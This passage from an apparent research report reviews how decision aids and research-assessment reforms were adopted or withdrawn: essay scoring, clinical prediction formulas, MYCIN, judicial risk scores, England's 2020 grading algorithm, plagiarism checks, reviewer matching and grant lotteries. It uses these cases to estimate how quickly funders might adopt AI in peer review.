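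An aid that was accurate at launch did not always stay accurate. Benjamin Keys and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared low-documentation loans to borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620, the threshold in the 1995 guidance. The borrowers were nearly identical, but loans above 620 were easier to resell and defaulted 10% to 25% more often. Apparently, lenders who expected to sell a loan relied on the score and checked the borrower less carefully.

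### Automated essay scoring in large examinations

In 1966 the educational psychologist Ellis Page built a program that graded essays, but no large admissions test relied on one for the next three decades. The GMAT, the business school admissions test, created an opening when it added essays in 1994 and moved to computers in 1997. Hundreds of thousands of essays a year then arrived already typed, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the non-profit that ran the test, was paying two people to read each one.

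In February 1999 ETS replaced one of the two readers with its own program, e-rater. The remaining reader and the program each scored the essay on a scale up to 6, and another person read it if their scores differed by more than one point. ETS built the scoring model by finding which measurable features, such as sentence variety, transition words and vocabulary, went with high marks in a few hundred essays that people had already graded. Neither the test-takers nor the individual graders had a say in the change.

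The machine's role varied as the practice spread.

| Year | Examination | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | GMAT | Replaced one of two human readers |
| 2008 | GRE, for graduate schools | Checked a single human score; a second person read the essay if the two differed too much |
| 2009–2010 | TOEFL, for English learners | Contributed to the score beside one human reader |
| 2024 | Texas school tests | Scored most written answers; people re-scored about a quarter |

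ETS defended the program mainly by citing how often its scores agreed with those of human readers. Before the launch, Jill Burstein and colleagues at ETS found that e-rater came within one point of a human reader on 87% to 94% of essays, depending on the question. In live use, e-rater and the human reader differed by more than one point on fewer than 3% of essays, about the same rate as two human readers.

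Agreement within one point is an easy test to pass. Suppose human readers give 5% of essays a 2, 20% a 3, 40% a 4, 25% a 5 and 10% a 6. A program that gave every essay a 4 without reading it would be within one point 85% of the time. In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner used a more demanding statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, to compare nine scoring programs with human graders on eight sets of school essays. The programs did roughly as well as the people. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that several of the sets consisted of answers about a paragraph long, which are easier to grade by surface features than real essays.

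In 2014, Perelman and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. ETS had already found a similar weakness. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues invited outsiders to write essays that would fool the program, and one of them got the top score by writing a few paragraphs and repeating them 37 times.

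This criticism matters less for the GMAT because a person also read each essay. That reader would have given nonsense a very low mark, and the gap between the two scores would have sent the essay to a second person. The risk is greater when the program scores alone. It is also greater when an essay is padded rather than absurd, because a human reader may give it a middling mark, too close to the program's to prompt a second reading.

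Average agreement between a scoring program and human readers can hide differences between groups. Brent Bridgeman and colleagues at ETS reported in 2012 that the essay-scoring program e-rater gave test-takers from mainland China noticeably higher scores than human readers did, and African American test-takers somewhat lower ones. We can't tell from this comparison whether the program, the readers or both were at fault, because it has no independent measure of writing ability.

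Most of the evidence on essay scoring also doesn't show whether decisions improved. ETS fitted e-rater to human marks, so high agreement could show at most that the program reproduced those marks cheaply and consistently, not that business schools admitted better students. The "la Caixa" screen has the same limit because it learned from past funding decisions.

Texas is the clearest example of why an examiner went from using a machine alongside human graders to relying mostly on the machine. State law had capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of each school test, which greatly increased the number of written answers. For 2024, the Texas Education Agency introduced an automated scoring program and planned to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary graders, down from about 6,000 the year before. It expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. Some other states, including Utah, had made this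 change earlier. Texas made it 25 years after the GMAT adopted automated scoring, when there were more answers to grade than the state wanted to pay people to read.

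## Why did other accurate decision aids stall or get withdrawn?

Clinics adopted CAD without good evidence that it helped, but other decision aids with better evidence failed to catch on. Studies since the 1950s have shown that simple formulas predict as well as psychologists do, yet most psychologists don't use one. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia received risk scores with every eligible case and relied on them less over time. In England, the government abandoned a grading algorithm four days after students received their results. Some of these aids were also less accurate in practice than in their first trials.

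### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways to make predictions about a person, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. An expert can weigh the facts about the person mentally (the clinical method), or a fixed rule can combine them, for example by adding up points (the statistical method). Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the rule did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

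Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described a typical case in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Lewis Goldberg had asked 29 clinicians to decide from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg's rule added the patient's scores on three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracted the scores on two others and labelled the patient psychotic if the total reached 45. The rule was right 70% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the clinicians and 67% for the best of them.

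A rule this crude can beat experts because it always gives the same answer to the same facts. Suppose an expert follows a sensible formula whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, where 1 would be perfect. If tiredness, mood and the order of the files add random variation to the expert's ratings as large as the variation from the formula, the correlation falls to about 0.35, and the expert does worse than the formula alone. Experts also give weight to facts that don't matter, and they often can't correct the habit because they never learn how their cases turned out. Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that weight every fact equally often beat experts, provided that someone had picked the right facts.

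Experts know things that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should overrule the formula. In practice, experts overrule formulas too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl cite a study of diagnosing brain disease in which a formula was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when they could see the formula's answer. Seeing the answer helped them a lot, but they would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

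In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In many of the others the two were about equally accurate, so the formula's advantage was often that it was cheaper.

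Clinicians mostly ignored these results. In *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), Vrieze and Grove wrote to 491 clinical psychologists, and 183 replied. Of those, 98% made predictions by clinical judgement and 31% used formulas at all. The true share of formula users may be lower, since psychologists interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The most common reason given for not using formulas was that the approach was conceptually misguided.

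A common objection to statistical decision aids is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats an individual. Meehl replied that a person forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose the revolver with one bullet over the one with five. Scientists raise a similar objection to scoring research, because every project is supposed to be unique.

Training may matter as well. Vrieze and Grove found that how much a psychologist's graduate school had discussed formulas explained most of the other patterns in their data, though none of their predictors of use held up in a check on fresh data. Fokkema, Smits and colleagues (2015) reported in *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods* that formulas were still not in wide clinical use, sixty years after Meehl's book, and suggested that decision rules might suit clinicians better than the usual weighted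 sums.

### MYCIN and the abdominal pain program

In the 1970s a team at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections using if-then rules drawn from specialists. It started from a list of 120 organisms and prompted the doctor for evidence for or against each likely one.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. In every case, five Stanford specialists, three less experienced people and MYCIN each prescribed a treatment from the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside experts then rated all ten prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

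| Prescriber | Prescriptions rated acceptable | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 42.5% | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to say that it matched the specialists on these cases. The experts also often disagreed with one another, accepting on average only 55.5% of what five respected colleagues prescribed.

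MYCIN's builders stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978, before the results appeared in print. Their retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, says they had always intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and that they stopped because of what they had learned about putting a program into clinical use. A consultation could take half an hour because MYCIN had no link to the patient's records and the doctor had to type everything in. The blind evaluation could not reveal this problem because the researchers had prepared the summaries and run the program themselves.

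A British program for diagnosing abdominal pain did reach the wards. Acute abdominal pain can mean appendicitis, which needs surgery, or something harmless that passes by itself, and the first doctor to see the patient is often a junior one. The program used Bayes's theorem to compare the patient's symptoms with the records of 6,000 earlier patients. Suppose 25 out of 100 patients have appendicitis and 50 have harmless pain, and a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Then 20 patients with the tenderness have appendicitis and 10 have harmless pain, so a patient with the tenderness is twice as likely to have appendicitis as harmless pain. The program did this for many symptoms and diseases at once.

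*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen at eight centres before the computers arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and surgeons did far fewer unnecessary operations. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, which could easily be chance.

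The computer accounted for only part of these gains. Doctors in the trial also had to fill in a structured form listing the symptoms to check. In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues divided the doctors into groups to separate the effects. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and a computer, so more than half of the improvement came with the forms alone. Some of it also came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis, which counted as an error, fell from 14% to 2%. Because the main comparison was between two periods, other changes at those hospitals could also have contributed.

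Of the 76 users who answered a survey afterwards, about 94% wanted the system to be more widely available, though 30% found it slow when they were busy. Adams and colleagues recommended wider use throughout the National Health Service and estimated direct savings of about £5 million a year.

In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England introduced the computer-aided system for diagnosing abdominal pain on a trial basis, but a year later only two still used it routinely. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed the people involved and found that senior doctors did not back the system, junior doctors disliked it and there was too little clerical help. The need for clerical help was easy to overlook in the original trial, because research assistants had operated the computer in about 40% of the cases where it was used.

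The program also performed poorly at other hospitals. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of them, while the clinicians were right in 65%. Those clinicians were already as accurate as the English doctors had become with forms and computers, although differences between the patients may explain part of that. In a review published the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton noted that hospitals made little use of such programs and advised researchers to concentrate on the structured forms and on feedback to doctors. A hospital that dropped the computer in 1989 and kept the form may have chosen sensibly. Journals and funders could likewise find that a better review form gives them part of what they hope to get from AI.

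### Risk scores that judges could overrule

Doctors could leave the computer switched off. In US courts, legislators and officials gave judges risk scores but left the decisions to them. These pretrial and sentencing scores use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date.

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020), which was reporting on a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), drew on more than a million cases and found that the total number of people released before trial rose only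 slightly, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

By 2016, all of Kentucky's courts had adopted risk scores, but the scores changed few decisions, and fewer over time. The same could happen at a funder that attaches an AI score to every application.

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s so that judges could divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion. The two groups were otherwise almost alike, so a difference in their sentences was probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore took the recommendations into account,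 but they still diverted fewer than half of all the offenders recommended for diversion.

Overall, Virginia locked up as many nonviolent offenders as it would have without the scores, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

The main reason seems to be that judges' aims differed from those the tool was built for. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the recommendations exactly, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges departed from the tool systematically and suggest that they had other objectives. A grants panel that wants to support new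 investigators or an unfashionable field may depart from even an accurate AI merit score for a similar reason.

The tool was also a weak predictor. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, so judges lost little by ignoring the score.

Judges' career incentives may also have mattered. In a 2018 report for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, Stevenson and Doleac argued that the way Kentucky and Virginia select their judges rewards them for appearing tough on crime. Releasing someone who then commits a crime may damage a judge's career, while jailing a harmless person rarely does. Virginia's experience with risk scores for sex offenders fits this account. The state designed the scores to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise, mainly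 from interviews with judges, that low scores gave judges cover for leniency.

Programme officers at a funder have the opposite incentive. A project they reject never fails in public, so they risk little by confirming a machine's rejection, unless the applicants find out and object, as they did at CRANE.

### England's 2020 exam grades

English students take A-level exams at 18, and universities choose applicants largely on the results. When the government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, asked each school to estimate every student's grade and rank its students in each subject. Teachers' estimates were generous, so Ofqual used an algorithm to bring the grades into line with earlier years.

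For most subjects in most schools, the algorithm started with the grades the school's students had earned from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted this distribution for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, then assigned grades in the order that teachers had ranked the students. Suppose a school had 20 physics students, and nobody had earned the top grade in the previous three years. Unless the new class had much stronger earlier exam results, its best student could not get the top grade either, however high the teacher's estimate. For very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, Ofqual relied on the teachers' estimates instead.

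The algorithm kept grades close to the previous year's, as it was designed to do. When students received their results on 13 August, 27.9% of grades were an A or A*, compared with 25.4% in 2019. But 39.1% of grades were lower than teachers had estimated, and thousands of students lost university offers.

Students objected mainly that their grades depended on other people's past results. A strong student at a school with weak results had no way to prove they were an exception, and appeals generally had to go through the school. Students also objected that the rule for small classes favoured private schools, which have more small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. Protesters chanted abuse about the algorithm outside the education ministry.

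On 17 August the government backed down and let every student keep the teacher's estimate if it was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, far above any previous year, and some universities had more students than they had room for. The public accepted these grades much more readily, although they were a worse guide to how students compared with those of earlier years. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned within two weeks. England had gone ahead with its adjusted results on 13 August, even though Scotland had scrapped similar adjustments two days earlier.

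A funder's triage is unlikely to cause as much uproar as exam grades, which affect hundreds of thousands of families on a single morning. The timing of the reversals is more instructive, because Ofqual and CRANE both reversed course within weeks of people learning their results, whereas the earlier formula for reversals assumes the same chance of withdrawal every year. A forecaster should put much of the risk of withdrawal right after the first decisions and expect it to be lower for a scheme that survives them.

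### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Clinicians, junior doctors and judges had practical reasons to set an aid aside, but psychologists have also asked whether people dislike taking advice from a formula. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon a formula after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

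In one experiment, participants had to predict how well business students would do from their admissions files. Some first watched a statistical model make practice predictions and saw how far off it was. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own. About 65% of those who had not seen the model's predictions chose the model, compared with about 25% of those who had. Participants forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's, even though people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the experiments that used this task.

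In 2018 the same researchers found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Participants predicted students' percentile scores on a standardised test and chose whether to use a model's forecasts. About 70% chose the model when they could change its forecasts, compared with just under half when they could not. The share was almost the same whether they could move a forecast by ten points or only by two. A reviewer who uses a chatbot privately can rewrite every word, whereas a panel that receives a fixed score cannot change it, so these results favour level 2 over levels 4 and 5.

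Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite finding in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those told it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice on average, and the others moved theirs 30%. With a first guess of 150 pounds and advice of 170, those shifts would give second guesses of 159 and 156.

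The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most of Dietvorst's participants in that position also chose the model. Dietvorst's participants were also choosing between their own judgement and the model's, whereas Logg's compared two sources of advice. When Logg and her colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm shrank.

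Later experiments suggest that trust in algorithms depends on the type of task. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, and trust them more if the experimenter describes the same task as measurable. People would therefore trust an algorithm more to check a budget than to judge originality. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti (2020) found that people avoid algorithms most when outcomes are hard to predict. They seem to prefer a method with some chance of being almost exactly right to one that is closer on average. Many people on grant panels hope to spot a breakthrough, so they may not want a formula that is consistently mediocre at finding one.

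Nearly all of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. Logg, Minson and Moore also tested 70 national security professionals whose jobs involve forecasting. These professionals gave advice less weight than the public did, whatever its source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

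## How quickly has science changed its own ways of judging research?

Science's past reforms to how it judges research are the closest reference class for AI in peer review, because the same kinds of editors, conference organisers and funding boards had to approve them. Journals and conferences quickly adopted software that checks manuscripts or finds reviewers, but methods that took part of the decision away from experts spread much more slowly. Italy and the UK both studied replacing reviewers with citation formulas and decided to keep the reviewers. Only about 15 funders tried a grant lottery in the 12 years after the first one.

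### Plagiarism and image checks

In 2008 Crossref, a membership organisation that registers scholarly publications, launched a shared service for detecting copied text, now called Similarity Check. When an editor submits a manuscript, Turnitin's software compares it with published work. The editor gets a similarity score and a marked-up list of matches, according to Crossref's *Similarity Check*. The editor still has to judge whether the overlap matters, because a reused description of a standard method can score as high as stolen results.

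Turnitin reports the number of participating publishers for several years and a later total of just over 1,500. The table uses 1,500 as the ceiling and compares growth in the number of publishers with the average Bass curve described earlier.

| Year | Publishers taking part | Share of 1,500 | Average Bass curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 | 1% | 0% |
| 2011 | 283 | 19% | 15% |
| 2013 | over 800 | 53% | 33% |
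| 2017 | 1,270 | 85% | 74% |

Publishers joined faster than the average curve predicts, though nobody in 2008 could have known how many would eventually join. Crossref's own counts differ slightly. *Now put your hands up! (for a Similarity Check update)* (2017) reports 16 members at the launch, over 1,300 by April 2017, and more than four million manuscripts checked by members in 2016.

The adoption rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by publishers or by published works. Crossref had 21,000 member organisations around the end of 2024, according to Crossref's *Similarity Check news*, so 1,500 publishers would be about 7% of them. But by 2017, participating publishers had supplied 60 million of the 88 million works registered with Crossref, or 68%, because a few large publishers produce most of the literature and they joined early. A forecast that counts small and large journals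 equally would make official AI use look much rarer than most authors would find it.

Checks on images took longer because for years people had to do them by eye. Staff at the *Journal of Cell Biology* began inspecting the images in accepted papers in 2002. In 2016 Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang reported finding problematic images, mostly duplicates, in 3.8% of 20,621 papers from 40 journals. Few journals could inspect every paper this way until software could find duplicates, including rotated, flipped or resized ones.

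The American Association for Cancer Research began using the program Proofig in 2021. In the first 17 months, the program screened 1,367 manuscripts, and staff contacted authors about possible problems in 208 of them. Authors withdrew four papers, and most of the other queries had innocent explanations. *Science* and its sister journals adopted Proofig in January 2024. Large publishers now commonly run such checks, though there are no yearly counts as good as Crossref's.

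Both kinds of software are at level 1 of the five-level scale. They check for breaches of rules that journals already had, and they don't affect the editor's judgement of whether the science is good.

### Automated reviewer assignment

Computer scientists proposed automated reviewer assignment long before conferences needed it. In 1992 Susan Dumais and Jakob Nielsen published a method for matching manuscripts to reviewers by comparing their texts. Machine learning conferences did not use such matching routinely until Laurent Charlin and Richard Zemel built the Toronto Paper Matching System, which NeurIPS first used in 2010, 18 years after the method was published.

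The system uses the texts to score how well reviewers match papers, much as funders' software does. Another program then assigns reviewers to maximise the total score, while ensuring that every paper gets enough reviews and nobody gets too many. In 2012 Charlin and Zemel connected the system to Microsoft's conference management software, which many organisers already used. By 2013 the leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision had widely adopted it. Organisers had hundreds of papers to assign on a short deadline, and they could still correct the assignments by hand.

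The large conferences now depend on automated systems to assign reviewers, often using newer language models. Some also add randomness, as Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) note in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. Authors and reviewers had formed collusion rings to review one another's papers favourably, and limiting the chance that any reviewer gets a particular paper makes this harder.

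Most evidence on the accuracy of matching programs came after they were adopted. In 2023 Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues asked researchers to rate how well they understood papers they had recently read, then tested whether the programs could identify which of two papers suited a researcher better. The programs were wrong in 12% to 30% of easy cases and 36% to 43% of hard ones.

The organisers of the Metascience 2025 conference tested a language model for matching reviewers to submissions, without letting the trial affect the programme. They compared the model's match scores with 1,323 ratings that reviewers gave of their own suitability, covering 441 submissions. The scores predicted the ratings, but *Funder experimentation with AI* (Stafford, 2026) answers only "maybe" to whether the model would improve on human matching. Funders adopted machine matching later than conferences did, and the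 Swiss National Science Foundation began using it in the life sciences in 2020.

Automated reviewer assignment is a partial exception to the pattern of slow reform. It spread quickly even though it changes who judges a paper. But human experts still do the judging, and conference organisers could introduce it without asking anyone to give up a vote.

### Citation metrics in national assessments

Citation metrics measure how often other papers cite an article or a journal's articles. They are cheap to collect, so governments that grade whole universities have been tempted to use them instead of reviewers.

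When Italy's evaluation agency, ANVUR, assessed research published from 2004 to 2010, it used an algorithm in most sciences to grade each article by its citations and the standing of its journal. Reviewers graded articles for which those two measures conflicted. The humanities relied on peer review throughout.

ANVUR also had reviewers grade about 9,200 of the articles that the algorithm could grade. Agreement between the reviewers and the algorithm, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.38. ANVUR considered this good enough to use both methods in one exercise, but Alberto Baccini and Giuseppe De Nicolao argued in 2016 that it was poor. Agreement was higher in economics and statistics, at 0.54, but they pointed out that the panel there had run its comparison differently.

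A low kappa shows that replacing reviewers with the algorithm would change many grades. It does not show that the algorithm was worse than a reviewer, because two reviewers of the same article agreed with each other no better than the algorithm did with reviewers. A second comparison, on articles from 2011 to 2014, also found weak agreement. For research from 2015 to 2019, ANVUR returned to reviewers, who could consult citation figures in fields where these made sense.

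The UK considered the same change but never made it. In 2006 the government announced that metrics would largely replace peer review in its university assessments after 2008. After a pilot, England's funding council concluded that citation data were not robust enough, and only some science panels consulted them in the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF). In 2015 *The Metric Tide*, an independent review led by James Wilsdon, compared metrics with the REF grades of individual papers. It found that metrics would give noticeably different results, and advised using them to support expert judgement rather than replace it.

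The REF allocates money to universities, so comparing metrics with reviewers on individual papers may be the wrong test. In 2019 Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman compared the results for whole institutions. They found that metrics agreed relatively well with reviewers in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and might offer an alternative to them in those fields. The REF still kept its reviewers, as it did after the 2022 study of machine learning.

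Researchers had also begun to organise against metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, urged funders and universities to stop judging individual papers and scientists by the impact factor, a journal's average citation rate. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. In 2022 a European agreement committed its signatories to rely mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre. More than 700 organisations have joined. A funder that wants to introduce AI merit scores today may well have signed one of these documents, and would then have to explain how the scores are consistent with it.

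### Grant lotteries

In a partial lottery, experts first remove the weak applications, and the funder then draws lots among some or all of the rest. The science journalist Daniel Greenberg proposed awarding grants by chance in 1998, as Stafford (2024) recounts in *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation*. Fifteen years later, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first public funder to try it.

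| First use | Funder | Running total | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Health Research Council of New Zealand | 1 | The pilot became a standard scheme |
| 2014 | Science for Technological Innovation (New Zealand) | 2 | The programme closed in 2024 |
| 2017 | Volkswagen Foundation (Germany) | 3 | The scheme ended in 2020 |
| 2018 | Swiss National Science Foundation | 4 | Lots became an option in all its schemes |
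| 2019 | Austrian Science Fund; New Frontiers in Research Fund (Canada) | 6 | Austria was still listed as a user in 2026 |
| 2022 | British Academy | 7 | It extended the trial |
| 2023 | Wellcome (UK); European Research Council | 9 | Wellcome used lots in one invitation-only call |
| By 2024 | Natural Environment Research Council (UK); Research Council of Norway; Novo Nordisk Foundation (Denmark); Science Foundation Ireland | 13 | The Irish funder merged into a new agency |
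| By 2025 | Formas (Sweden); German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education | 15 | The German funder draws lots before peer review |

The dates up to 2019 come mainly from the Research on Research Institute's *The experimental research funder's handbook*. *The Luck of the Draw* (Lewis-Wilson, Towers and colleagues, 2023) describes Wellcome's call, and *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, 2024) identifies most of the others. Some years are approximate. For example, Canada's fund closed its first competition in February 2019 (SSHRC, *New Frontiers in Research Fund*, 2018), so its lottery cannot be much older.

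The Volkswagen Foundation's lottery trial shows what a funder has to do to make this change. Its Experiment! scheme paid for risky ideas and funded only about 3.6% of applications. Staff worried that the jury, which mostly decided by consensus, was passing over young researchers, women and niche subjects. Some programme directors had reservations about a lottery, and the jury's reaction was mixed. The 14-member board debated a confidential paper on the proposal, then approved a four-round trial and money for an independent evaluation.

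The jury continued to choose its favourite 15 to 20 proposals each year. Staff then put every proposal the jury considered sound, usually 45 to 85 of them, into a bingo drum that had cost about $50, and drew as many winners as the jury had chosen. Winners never learned whether the jury or the draw had selected them. The foundation closed the scheme in 2020 because its policy is to end successful programmes once they have served their purpose, so the closure should not count as a reversal like CRANE's. DORA (2025) reported that one of the foundation's programme directors was still explaining the trial to other funders that year.

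In most funding lotteries, reviewers still decide many of the grants. The Swiss method, which Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) describe in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, estimates a range for the quality of each proposal and draws a line at the score of the last proposal the budget could cover. Suppose there is money for 30 grants. If 22 proposals have ranges entirely above the line, the funder pays for them all. If another 20 have ranges that cross the line, the funder draws lots among them for the remaining eight grants, so each has a 40% chance. Four of the 11 funders that Feliciani and colleagues classify use lots only to break ties. In their simulations, tie-breaking lotteries hardly differed from ordinary peer review. Feliciani and colleagues knew of no funder that had ever stopped using reviewers entirely.

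Lotteries don't remove all arbitrary decisions. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that, in real review data, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, because it could move the proposal into or out of the draw. They also proved that a funder that fully trusts its own statistical model of the reviews can always do as well without randomness. The case for a lottery therefore has to rest on distrust of the scores or on a goal other than picking the best projects.

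Most funders that adopt partial randomisation do so for fairness, according to *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023). The paper found that the benefits remained unproven and that a good trial would be hard to run. A call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate produces only ten funded projects to compare.

The savings from lotteries are uncertain too. Funders that had pioneered them called the savings "negligible" and worried about their reputations, Times Higher Education reported. The British Academy introduced its lottery for grants of up to £10,000, according to Times Higher Education's *British Academy trials awarding research grants by lottery* (2022). The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended* reports that applications have risen from about 600 per round to over 1,100. Assessors must check every application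 before the draw, so the extra applications could easily cancel out any time saved on each one. An AI screen that makes applying feel quicker or fairer could attract more applications in the same way.

The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education moved its lottery to the start of the funding process, before peer review. Applicants first send a summary of at most 1,500 characters, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter after the change. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* also reports that estimated costs fell and that applicants and reviewers found the method acceptable. These results compare periods before and after the change, so other causes are possible.

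This funder rejects people before any expert has assessed their idea, much as CRANE did, but it has not caused the same outcry. Its applicants had spent an hour or two writing rather than preparing a full proposal, and they knew that selection would be random. Rejection by lot also implies no judgment of the work, unlike rejection by an AI screen.

### Distributed peer review

In distributed peer review, applicants review one another's proposals. The US National Science Foundation tried it in one engineering programme in 2013. The Gemini Observatory, which runs two large telescopes, adopted it in 2015 for a programme of quick observing requests. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, has used it for most of its proposals since 2021. The Volkswagen Foundation has also tried it. Stafford's 2026 slides list an evaluation by the foundation's staff and outside researchers.

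Four starts in just over a decade, two of them for telescope time, are too few to estimate a useful rate. The method went furthest at an observatory, which grants hours of observation and receives a great many small requests at once. UKRI's plan to expand the method will be a better test for research funding.

### The yearly chance that a funder changes its decision rule

Nine years after it began, plagiarism screening covered publishers responsible for about two-thirds of registered works, whereas only about seven funders had tried a funding lottery nine years after New Zealand's first, most of them in a single small scheme. A publisher could buy plagiarism screening as a service without changing its editors' powers, while a funder that introduced a lottery had to persuade its board and panels to give up part of a decision.

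We can estimate the yearly chance that a funder starts using lotteries by dividing first uses by funder-years, as we did earlier for AI screening. No complete register of research funders exists, so the table uses three possible totals. It dates first use to 2023 for the four "by 2024" funders and to 2025 for the two "by 2025" funders.

| Assumed number of funders | Yearly chance, 2013–2025 | Yearly chance, 2022–2025 | Five-year chance at the later rate |
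|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6% |

About 100 funders of reasonable size seems a sensible middle assumption. The later rate is roughly double the average for the whole period, which suggests that funders imitate one another. With nine first uses of lotteries since 2022, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of about 1% to 5% a year for 100 funders. The middle figure, 2.5%, is close to the earlier estimate of 2.6%, which rested on one event, the "la Caixa" Foundation's AI screening. That agreement is partly luck, but the lottery record makes a low single-digit rate more believable.

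These rates apply to one named reform in at least one scheme. A funder is more likely to make some change to its decision rule, because it could choose among lotteries, distributed review and several other reforms, but much less likely to apply a particular reform to most of its money. The count may also miss small funders whose lotteries nobody wrote about.

Large public funders need a separate estimate because they distribute much of the money and sources disagree about whether they have implemented partial lotteries. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, published in January 2025, states that the US National Science Foundation, UKRI, the European Research Council and the main French and German agencies had explored partial lotteries but that none had implemented one. However, Feliciani and colleagues list the Natural Environment Research Council, part of UKRI, as having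 done so, and Goldberg and colleagues list the European Research Council.

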